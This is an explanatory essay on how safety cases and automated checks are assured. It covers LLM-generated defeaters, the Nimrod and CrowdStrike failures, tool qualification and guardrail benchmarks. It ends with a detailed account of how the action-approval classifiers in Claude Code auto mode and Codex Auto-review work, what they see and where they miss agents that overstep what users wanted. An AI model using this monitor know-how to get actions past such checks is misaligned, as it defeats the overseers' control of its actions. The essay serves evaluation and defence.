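In Viger's *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, each of which was supposed to identify a flaw, locate it in the case and explain why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and only about 5% were beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety cases. They added about 32% of its suggestions and found the suggestions quick to review.

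### Can software score the defeaters too?

If a model can produce hundreds of doubts, software that picks out the good ones would help. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried this on the defeaters from Viger's project, which covered an adaptive cruise control system and the collider. Two reviewers had rated each part of every defeater 0 (missing), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). They often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.44, and it was −0.02 for the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters.

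Rohlinger and colleagues used the language model BERT to turn each defeater into a list of 768 numbers, and added measures of how closely the defeater matched the part of the safety case it challenged. They trained classifiers mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had rated alike, and tested them on the disputed ones. They report an average F1 score of 0.84.

That figure is much less impressive than it looks. It seems to count a rating as correct if it matches either reviewer. The same classifier's F1 scores against each reviewer separately were between 0.43 and 0.69. The classifier also gave the top rating to 169 of the 184 parts, whereas one reviewer gave it to 102 and the other to 125.

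The cruise control figures show how easy the test was. One reviewer found the reasons for 27 of the 42 disputed defeaters reasonable, and the other found 22 reasonable. Their kappa on this set was −0.50, which means they agreed on only 11. A program that called all 42 reasonable would therefore have matched at least one reviewer on 40.

Rohlinger and colleagues also point out that the classifier agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but they chose the test set because the reviewers disagreed on it, so almost anything would have looked consistent by comparison. The classifier's kappa with a reviewer was between −0.1 and 0.1 on five of the eight comparisons for the flaw and the reason, and it was clearly better than chance on only two, at 0.34.

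### NASA's objections

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center investigated whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for using language models to write or review safety arguments. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a test of whether the tools worked.

Some of these tests quizzed a model on notation, for example by asking how many kinds of element GSN has or having it draw a goal with two smaller goals underneath. Graydon and Lehman objected that the answers are in online manuals, and that making a safety argument takes much more than knowing the notation.

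Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman's example appears to be the collider test in *CoDefeater*. They objected that the human-written examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might be repeating text from that data. They also objected that the examples were small academic ones that left out most of what certification involves. Typical published examples mention little of the detailed standards a real aircraft has to satisfy for developing its systems, assessing their safety, and assuring its software and electronics. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field.

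The objection about memory is weaker for the drone battery, because Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written that safety case themselves. The model did about as well on it as on the collider. But batteries fail in familiar ways, and 20 defeaters are too few to be conclusive. The objection about size also applies to the later work. The largest case Yu and his colleagues used has 76 elements, which is very small compared with a 500-page document.

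Other tests compared models or prompts with one another. Such tests can help improve a tool, but the best tool tested may still be worse than an engineer working without one. Graydon and Lehman wanted comparisons with realistic alternatives. For instance, if a model has learned common patterns of doubt, we could instead give engineers a checklist of those patterns, much as Fagan's inspectors worked from lists of past errors.

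They also asked how searching for defeaters relates to the safety analysis engineers already do. Many published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a hazard analysis should have found. A tool that finds them again may add little, and a tool that replaces the hazard analysis would have to be at least as good as the analysis it replaces.

Graydon and Lehman's most basic objection was that thinking is the hard part of writing a safety argument, and that automation mostly saves typing. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", meaning text written without regard for whether it is true, to describe what language models produce. Their example was Google's AI summary for a search about safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems. The summary was about masks, gloves and full body suits. That mistake is easy to spot, but people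 would also have to catch subtle ones. Graydon and Lehman noted that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and that we don't know how well people do it.

### Does a bad suggestion only cost time?

Viger answers some of these concerns by using the model to generate defeaters, which are questions for an engineer to review, instead of claims. If a model writes that "infrared sensors let the car brake safely at night" about a car with no infrared sensors, an engineer who believes it becomes falsely confident. A wrong defeater creates false doubt, and the team wastes time or becomes too cautious. He also proposes the tool as a supplement to engineers' own search, never a replacement.

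This is a good argument about individual suggestions, but it doesn't cover doubts the model fails to raise, which matter more if engineers stop looking for their own. In Viger's user study, only the people identified about 23% of the defeaters and only the model identified about 30%, so presumably both found the remaining 47%. On those figures, people working without the tool would have found 70% of the defeaters, and people who accepted the model's list and stopped there would have had 77%.

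So a lazy team with the tool might list slightly more doubts than a diligent team without it. But the number of doubts is a poor measure of a review, because one doubt can matter more than all the others together. GPT-3.5 tended to miss doubts about hidden assumptions, and the flaw in the thruster case involves a hidden assumption.

Bloomfield's own experience raises the same worry. He used ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for claims from a project called Hardens. Their lists contained many sensible doubts, and comparing them helped him see that they rested on different assumptions about what the safety case covered. Neither list included the defeater he considered most important, although they did include the general class it belonged to. He described the process as "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace thinking, because long, persuasive lists obscure the few issues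 that matter.

He also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method for counting fish. If you catch and tag *n*<sub>1</sub> fish, release them, and later catch *n*<sub>2</sub> fish of which *m* have tags, the lake holds roughly

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

If two models each listed 30 defeaters and shared 15, they would have found 45 between them, and the formula would estimate a total of 60, leaving 15 that neither had found. Bloomfield's full lists gave an estimate of about 70, but he called the exercise speculative. The formula assumes that the two lists are independent, but models trained on similar text tend to produce the same defeaters. This makes *m*, the number they share, too large, so the formula probably underestimates how many defeaters are missing.

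Engineers can partly protect themselves by writing down their own doubts before they see the model's. The practitioners in Viger's study found the tool especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass. Recording why somebody dismissed a doubt also helps. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for this, with fields for the reasoning, the assumptions behind it and how severe the consequences could be, so that a later reviewer can audit the decision.

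Viger's argument would fail if software filtered the defeaters before an engineer saw them. A busy team might be tempted to use an automatic score this way. If a good defeater then scored low, a real doubt would be lost from the review, and nobody would know it had existed.

### The Nimrod safety case

Comparing software with an ideal human reviewer would be unfair. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturers had finished its safety case the year before. The safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

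Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write the safety case, and few knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks in it were still open or inadequately addressed, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case also didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the section of the aircraft where the fire started.

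The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (Haddon-Cave's review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Audits tended to examine the process and not the substance, and authors set out to show that a system was safe instead of asking why it might not be. He also warned about GSN, having seen diagrams yards long whose complexity gave people false comfort.

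Nimrod supports both sides of the argument about software. A simple check of form could have listed every open risk, which might have made the sign-off more awkward. A language model asked for defeaters would probably have suggested that fuel could leak onto something hot. But the reviewers had already failed to act on a document that left these risks open, and they could have ignored another list too. The maintainers knew the most about the ageing aircraft, but they had never contributed to the safety case, so no software could have found their knowledge in it.

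Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were invaluable if people used them as an aid to thinking. He recommended writing them in-house, keeping them short and giving front-line staff a major role. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The British government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's presentation *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name.

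### Safety cases for AI systems

People now also write safety cases for AI systems themselves. Yu and his colleagues list UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles, among the standards that promote safety cases. They also mention a 2025 method in which a GPT model proposes defences against threats to an AI system and writes the assurance case.

A safety case for a general-purpose model can have the same structure. A hypothetical case for a chatbot might claim that nobody can use it to get detailed help with chemical weapons, and cite thousands of hours of attacks on its safety classifiers as evidence. Every claim would have support. But in Anthropic's first large test of this kind, people attacked only an overcautious prototype, not the less restrictive version that followed. A safety case for the later version that cited this test would be correctly structured, even though its evidence was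 about a different system.

AI developers change their models often, so this kind of mismatch could easily become common. Viger's group is studying whether language models can identify which parts of a safety case an update affects. In early tests, the language models did well on very restricted changes, such as replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. Real updates to an AI model are harder, because retraining can change its behaviour in ways that nobody intended. It would be harder still for a developer who had to present a safety case before continuing a large training run, since most of the evidence would come from a less capable model than the run was meant to produce.

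Using an AI model to review the case adds further risks. Bloomfield lists hallucination, scheming and misalignment among them, and notes that the models are articulate and persuasive. If the reviewing model is closely related to the one under review, the two may share blind spots, and the reviewer's failure to find a defeater would be weak evidence that there isn't one.

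## How is a check itself tested before it is trusted?

Safety cases often cite the results of automated checks, so a faulty check can undermine an otherwise careful argument. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world, after an automated check had passed it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The update disrupted services at hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

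### How a bad file passed

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of an attack. Between releases of the software itself, the company sends out small files that list new patterns to look for. A part of Falcon called the Content Interpreter compares these patterns with what the computer is doing. Before a file goes out, a separate program called the Content Validator checks it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the failure developed:

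1. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon added a type of pattern for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. A definitions file gave this type 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied values for only 20.
2. The developers ran 12 automated test cases. In all of them, field 21 contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the interpreter never had to look up a 21st value.
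3. A stress test in March used a pattern that matched every possible value, and it passed too. The first four patterns that customers received also had a wildcard in field 21 and worked normally.
4. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in field 21. The validator compared the file with the definitions, which listed 21 fields, and passed it.
5. The interpreter tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, so the error brought down the whole computer.

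CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the decision to release the file to the tests in March, the earlier patterns that had worked, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", none of which was evidence about field 21.

The validator seems to have compared the file with the definitions correctly, but the definitions were wrong about Falcon. CrowdStrike nonetheless calls the validator's mistake a logic error. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes between a checker that applies its formal criterion correctly and a criterion that captures what people need. CrowdStrike needed a file that Falcon could read. Testing the validator against the definitions would have found no fault, whereas loading the new file on one real computer would probably have exposed the problem in minutes.

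The company now does this for every new pattern and sends new files to a small group of computers first. It also tests each field with a specific criterion and has added the missing check on the length of the list. Static analysers look for missing checks of this kind.

### How much evidence does a tool need?

Regulated industries decide in advance how much evidence a tool needs before its results can replace other work. In aviation, the main document on tool qualification is DO-330. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as part of an acceptable but not compulsory route to approval. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the aim of qualification is to ensure that the tool provides at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

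According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, a tool needs qualification only if developers rely on its output without verifying it. The evidence required then depends on what the tool could get wrong and how critical the aircraft software is. Level A software is the most critical of the four levels in the table, and TQL-1 is the most demanding of the five tool qualification levels.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
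|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Fail to detect an error, when developers also use its result to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Fail to detect an error, with no such wider use | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The more engineers rely on a tool, the stricter the qualification it needs. For example, a static analyser might check that every loop has a limit. If engineers still read every loop themselves, the analyser needs no qualification. If they stop reading the loops, it needs TQL-5. If they also drop some tests for hangs because the analyser has passed the code, it needs the stricter TQL-4 for the most critical software.

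CrowdStrike's validator would arguably belong in the middle row, since the company relied on a pass instead of testing each new file in the interpreter. Qualification might still have missed the fault if the testers had taken their expected results from the same definitions file as the validator.

Tools used to develop or verify another tool can need qualification too. According to FAS, a forum on aviation software standards, they need it if the other tool is at tool qualification level (TQL) 1 to 4 and nobody verifies their output. DO-330 isn't limited to aviation. AdaCore, a toolmaker, notes that each industry can adopt it and define its own criteria for choosing a level.

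Carmakers have a separate scheme in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. Developers first ask whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or leave one undetected. If it could, they rate how likely they are to prevent or detect that malfunction. A tool needs no qualification if its malfunctions can't have either effect, or if developers are highly confident that something else would catch its mistakes. Otherwise, the required evidence depends on the remaining doubt and on how dangerous a failure of the car's function would be. It can include a record of past use, an assessment of how the tool was developed, or tests of the tool itself.

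Under this scheme, a team can make a mediocre tool acceptable by adding a good check after it. CrowdStrike had no such check after its validator and sent the new file straight to customers.

### Why language models fit badly

A conventional tool has written requirements and gives the same output for the same input. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and is safe in everything it does. The IET expects AI systems to need "alternative safety arguments" because developers build them by very different methods from those in the conventional standards.

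When a language model applies a safety policy, the policy is the requirement, and nobody can list all the texts it covers. A developer can freeze the model, the prompt and the settings that control randomness so that the same text gets the same verdict. But this only makes the model's mistakes repeatable, as Tan points out about tools in general.

If the next check is another language model, it is also harder to argue that it would catch the first one's mistakes, because the two may miss the same cases. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found that their errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

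Current guidance only partly fills the gap. The IET recommends controlling and recording changes to the program, its data, the algorithm and any outside software. The European aviation regulator's 2024 concept paper classifies AI applications by how much authority the user keeps, and sets out a process for assuring what a system has learned. A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. These aviation documents mainly address AI applications and the learned components inside them, which is a different problem from qualifying a chatbot as a code reviewer.

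Tan proposes deciding for each small piece of engineering work whether AI should take part and what would justify accepting its output. That could be a deterministic check, a statistical test or the judgement of an authorised person. To try this, Tan divided a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 pieces. An AI model wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and the program had to pass 23 deterministic checks before anyone used it. Established software calculated the stresses. The results looked favourable, but there wasn't enough evidence that they would stay the same on a finer simulation grid, so under Tan's rules they went to an engineer instead of being recorded as a pass. This is one example by the framework's own author, who doesn't claim that it shows the wing part is safe.

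A statistical test is probably the most natural option for a language model, but Tan allows it only if the configuration is fixed, the reference labels are trustworthy, and the cases keep coming from the same population. The test also requires many cases.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a check reads the actions an AI agent is about to take. One action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. For 100,000 actions, the results would be roughly:

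| | Check flags | Check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 490 flags are real, so the precision is about 18%. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate,

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Eliminating every miss would raise the precision only to 20%, because acceptable actions are so numerous that they produce most of the flags. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 31%. Developers often test checks on collections with a much higher proportion of dangerous cases than occurs in practice. If half the actions in the test were dangerous, the same check would have a precision of 99.6%, which would greatly overstate how well it performs in use.

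The miss rate doesn't depend on how common the dangerous cases are, but their rarity makes it hard to measure. One permission check for a coding agent missed 9 of 52 dangerous actions in a test, or 17%. A common way to work out the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *q* is the observed rate, *n* the number of dangerous cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*q* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

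If a check misses 9 of 52 dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing the margin to 3 percentage points either way would take about 600 dangerous actions. If one in 1,000 actions in ordinary use is dangerous, somebody would have to label about 600,000 actions to find that many.

A perfect result also leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of getting through *n* independent dangerous cases without a miss is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%:

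*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

A check that catches all 50 dangerous cases in a test could still miss about 6% of them in use. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 dangerous cases with no misses.

These formulas assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the inputs the check will receive in use. An attacker can break the second assumption by searching for inputs that get past the check. The result also applies only to the configuration tested, so changing the model or rewording the policy requires testing the check again.

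### Planting faults and pairing cases

Dangerous cases are scarce, so engineers can create some by adding known faults to an acceptable program, then count how many the check finds. For example, to test an analyser for Holzmann's loop rule, someone could delete the limit from 50 loops. If the analyser flags 45 of them, its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%.

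The main weakness of seeded faults is that people tend to plant the ones they have already thought of. Nobody at CrowdStrike seems to have suspected field 21, so nobody would have planted a fault there. Working through the fields mechanically avoids this, as in CrowdStrike's new rule of testing every field with a specific criterion. Another option is to use real faults that someone has since repaired, as CheckerBench did for static analysers.

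A check that flags everything will find every seeded fault, so checks also need to be tested on acceptable cases. Contrast pairs do this with two cases that are identical except for the one fact that should change the verdict. A check has to get both right to pass the pair, so one that flags everything gets half of the cases right but passes none of the pairs.

### The same action with and without permission

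In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a set of such contrasts, called AuthorizationPairs, to test guardrails, the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. In one scenario, an agent tries to refund $75 to a customer's card. An active delegation allows refunds of up to $100, so this refund is permitted, but it would be forbidden if somebody had withdrawn the delegation.

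There are 50 scenarios, each with two lawful and two forbidden versions. The action, including the amount and the recipient, is the same in all four, so a guardrail can't do well just by treating refunds as risky. If the guardrail allows the action, software carries it out in a simulated environment and checks what happened. Any other output, including one the software can't read, blocks the action.

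Three people with experience in security labelled all 200 versions independently. All three agreed on 186, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. After they discussed the other 14, they changed three of the majority verdicts. Their agreement was far better than that of the reviewers of safety-case defeaters. But the labellers saw all four versions of a scenario together, which probably made the important difference easier to spot than it would be for someone approving a single request.

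#### Blocks that weren't denials

Jing and colleagues set aside 10 scenarios for development and tested the guardrails on the other 40, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. They tried the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with several answer formats. The "structured" format required the model to list the policy's requirements, its own findings and the evidence.

| Answer format | Forbidden actions carried out | Lawful actions carried out | Unusable answers |
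|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 5 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 0 of 160 |
| Structured | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 | 125 of 160 |
| Structured, with software enforcing the format | 0 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 160 |

With the structured format, the guardrail stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the model made a formatting mistake and the software couldn't read its answer. The same kind of mistake blocked 67 lawful actions. A developer who counted only how many forbidden actions were stopped would have thought the guardrail was perfect.

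Enforcing the format fixed this without giving the model any more information about permissions. Compared with the version that gave only a decision, the repaired guardrail allowed 13 more lawful actions but blocked two that had previously gone through, including the $75 refund. A business that handles refunds every day might care more about losing that one action than about gaining the 13 others. Jing and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a list of lawful requests in advance and rejecting any change to the guardrail that blocks one of them.

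A single run can also be misleading. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B three times with some randomness in its answers, the version that gave only a decision let through 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden actions. Someone applying the 3/*n* rule to the second run alone would have concluded that the miss rate was below about 4%, but in the third run it was 17.5%.

#### When permission is indirect

The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard got all 160 requests right. It missed none of the 80 forbidden requests, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 4%. The two forbidden versions of each scenario have a lot in common, and if we treat each of the 40 scenarios as one independent case, the bound is closer to 7%.

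The guardrail did much worse on a second set of 1,215 requests. These came from published examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that apply formal rules to decide who may access what, and whose decisions served as the reference labels. Gpt-oss-safeguard approved 12 of the 448 forbidden requests, a miss rate of 2.7%. It also denied 174 of the 767 permitted ones, a false alarm rate of about 23%. For example, it denied Diana access to an expense claim she had submitted. She had permission indirectly, because the rules let anyone who submits a claim edit it, and anyone who can edit a claim view it.

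Nobody needs a language model for these requests, because OpenFGA and Cedar can answer them exactly. They are useful as a test for the same reason. The results suggest that a perfect score on policies written in ordinary language doesn't carry over to formal rules, even when the requests are all about permission. (Both sets may be unlike real work in some respects. Jing and colleagues drafted the scenarios with help from AI, and the models may have seen the published examples in training.)

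They also used the second set to test guardrails in combination, where every guardrail has to approve a request. Alone, a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, approved one forbidden request and denied 10 lawful ones. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard stopped that approval but also blocked 171 lawful requests that the larger model had allowed. A team would accept that trade only if a wrong approval were far worse than a wrong denial.

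The combinations also show how much errors can overlap. Qwen3.5-9B approved 58% of the forbidden requests. If its errors had been independent of gpt-oss-safeguard's, it would have approved about 7 of the 12 forbidden requests that gpt-oss-safeguard approved, but it approved 11.

### Are tests written by people better?

Security tests are also automated checks. Each one tries an attack on a program and reports whether the program resisted it. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared tests written by people with tests written by an AI agent, using real vulnerabilities that programmers had since fixed.

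Wang and colleagues removed the feature affected by a known vulnerability from each program and had AI coding agents write it again, without telling them what the vulnerability had been. The agents produced 2,450 working solutions to 347 tasks. The researchers ran each solution against the security tests that came with the original repair and a new set written by an AI agent. To check the new tests, they used the original vulnerable program as a seeded fault already known to be dangerous, and kept a set only if at least one of its tests failed on that program and passed on the repaired one.

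The two sets of tests gave the same verdict on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers took that verdict as correct. For the other 179, they ran an attack on each solution to see which set was right and checked the results by hand.

| | Tests written by people | Tests written by the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (1,815 vulnerable solutions) | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| False alarm rate (635 secure solutions) | 16.7% | 2.8% |

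The difference in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, with 95% intervals of 12–22% and 1–5%. The miss rates are practically the same, but both are probably too low, because the researchers counted a vulnerable solution as secure if both sets of tests passed it. This would happen most often with attacks that neither the programmers nor the AI agent had thought of.

Low miss rates also look less reassuring when we count only the solutions that passed. Most of the agents' solutions were vulnerable, so even with few misses, about 5% of the solutions that passed the human-written tests were vulnerable, and about 4% of those that passed the AI agent's tests were too.

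#### What went wrong

Wang and colleagues then worked out why each of the 179 wrong verdicts had occurred.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Tests written by people | Tests written by the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: required a detail of the original repair | 68 | 4 |
| False alarm: required protection against a different weakness | 9 | 5 |
| False alarm: other causes | 29 | 9 |
| Miss: tried only one input or one route through the code | 23 | 11 |
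| Miss: could not have detected the attack | 7 | 14 |

Most of the false alarms from human-written tests occurred because the tests required the same repair the original programmers had chosen. For example, Keras, a library for building AI models, once had a flaw that let a downloaded model file run hidden code when someone opened it. The repaired version refuses to open such a file and shows an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution", and the human-written test checked for those words. One agent's solution also refused to open the file but showed a different message, and another opened it in a restricted way that kept any hidden code from running. Both solutions were secure, but the human-written test rejected them. The AI agent's test passed both because it put harmless code in a file and checked whether the code ran.

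The second example is markdownify, which converts web pages into plain text with simple formatting marks. It started each heading with one # sign per level and took the level directly from the page, so a page with a heading of level two billion could make the program use up all its memory. The original repair treats any level above six as six, and the human-written test required exactly that. Four agents' solutions failed this test because they treated such headings as ordinary text, which is just as safe. The AI agent's test checked only that the output stayed short.

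This comparison is a little unfair to the programmers. They wrote their tests to keep their own fix working, and requiring a particular error message is reasonable for that purpose. The tests became unreliable when someone used them to judge other people's solutions. The same could easily happen to any check that a team borrows from another project.

Of the 25 misses by the AI agent's tests, 14 came from tests that couldn't have detected the attack at all, usually because they replaced part of the program with a simplified stand-in. In one example, the vulnerability was in how a program followed redirects from one web address to another, and the stand-in never followed any. Nine of the 14 misses came from a single project that relies on outside services, so the problem may be less common elsewhere. CrowdStrike's 12 test cases couldn't have detected the fault either, because of a wildcard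 in field 21.

Human-written tests rejected fewer secure solutions when they checked for the effect of the attack (12%) than when they checked for the result of the original repair (21%). The AI agent's tests showed no such benefit, with rates of 3% and 2% respectively. The agent checked for the effect of the attack in 87% of tasks, and people did so in 48%.

### Faults in the test material

Benchmarks, the sets of tasks that researchers use to test AI systems, contain many mistakes too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 published benchmarks. The model reported a major fault, such as a wrong reference answer or missing instructions, in 25.7% of the tasks. Of the nine subject areas, safety and alignment had the highest rate, at 42.2%. About half of the faults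 the model reported in safety tasks concerned how the answers were graded.

These percentages come from another automated check, which also makes errors. On one benchmark, the maintainers had independently corrected 21 faults. The model found 14 of them when it could also read records of AI agents attempting the tasks, so it missed 33% (95% interval about 17% to 55%). It reported 24 faults in total, of which 14 clearly matched a correction by the maintainers. Some of the other ten were probably real, since the maintainers hadn't corrected everything. The true share of faulty safety tasks could therefore be well above or below 42%, but it is high enough that a developer should read a sample of the cases before using a benchmark to decide whether to trust a check.

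## When can a check replace a person's approval?

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have instead started in "auto mode", in which a model decides whether an action may go ahead. OpenAI added a similar option, Auto-review, to its agent Codex in April 2026.

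The main reason for the change is approval fatigue, which means that people pay less attention when they have to approve many routine requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published five months later, reports 97%. These percentages don't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

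By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests altogether. So for many people, the realistic alternative to an automated check is running commands without any approval.

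### How auto mode and Auto-review work

Auto mode treats an action in one of three ways:

- Reading and searching files goes ahead, as does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
- Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the programmer can review them later in the project's version history.
- Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

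The classifier starts with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the acceptable actions, and the reasoning step reduced this to 0.4%.

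The reasoning step also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate was 6.6% for the filter alone and 17% for the two steps together, so most of the misses came from the reasoning step.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something, and removed the output because it might contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

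When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops. These limits reduce the damage from false alarms but not from misses, because the user never sees the actions that the classifier wrongly allows.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. Auto-review examines only requests to do something outside these limits. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI illustrate this with 10,000 actions:

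| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied | 7 |
| Codex found a safer way after a denial | 4 |
| Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

A user in manual mode would have had to answer 720 questions instead of three. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a separate Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it usually sees tool output and can look things up. It interrupts the work after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse.

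Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. It also approved 99.1% of requests in a sample from OpenAI's own use, where they compared its decisions with users' approvals. The second figure measures convenience more than safety, because if a user had approved something dangerous out of habit, Auto-review would have been counted as correct for approving it too.

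### People and the check on the same commands

For its announcement in August, Anthropic tested people in much the same way as engineers test a static analyser with seeded faults. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would have run if the tester had approved it.)

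The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers caught only 6 that it allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

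If a company had these testers read everything auto mode allowed, the number of misses would fall from 116 to 110. If their errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 misses, or about 16, leaving about 100.

The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and a second reviewer would have been most useful for those commands. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two difficult ones could explain the difference.

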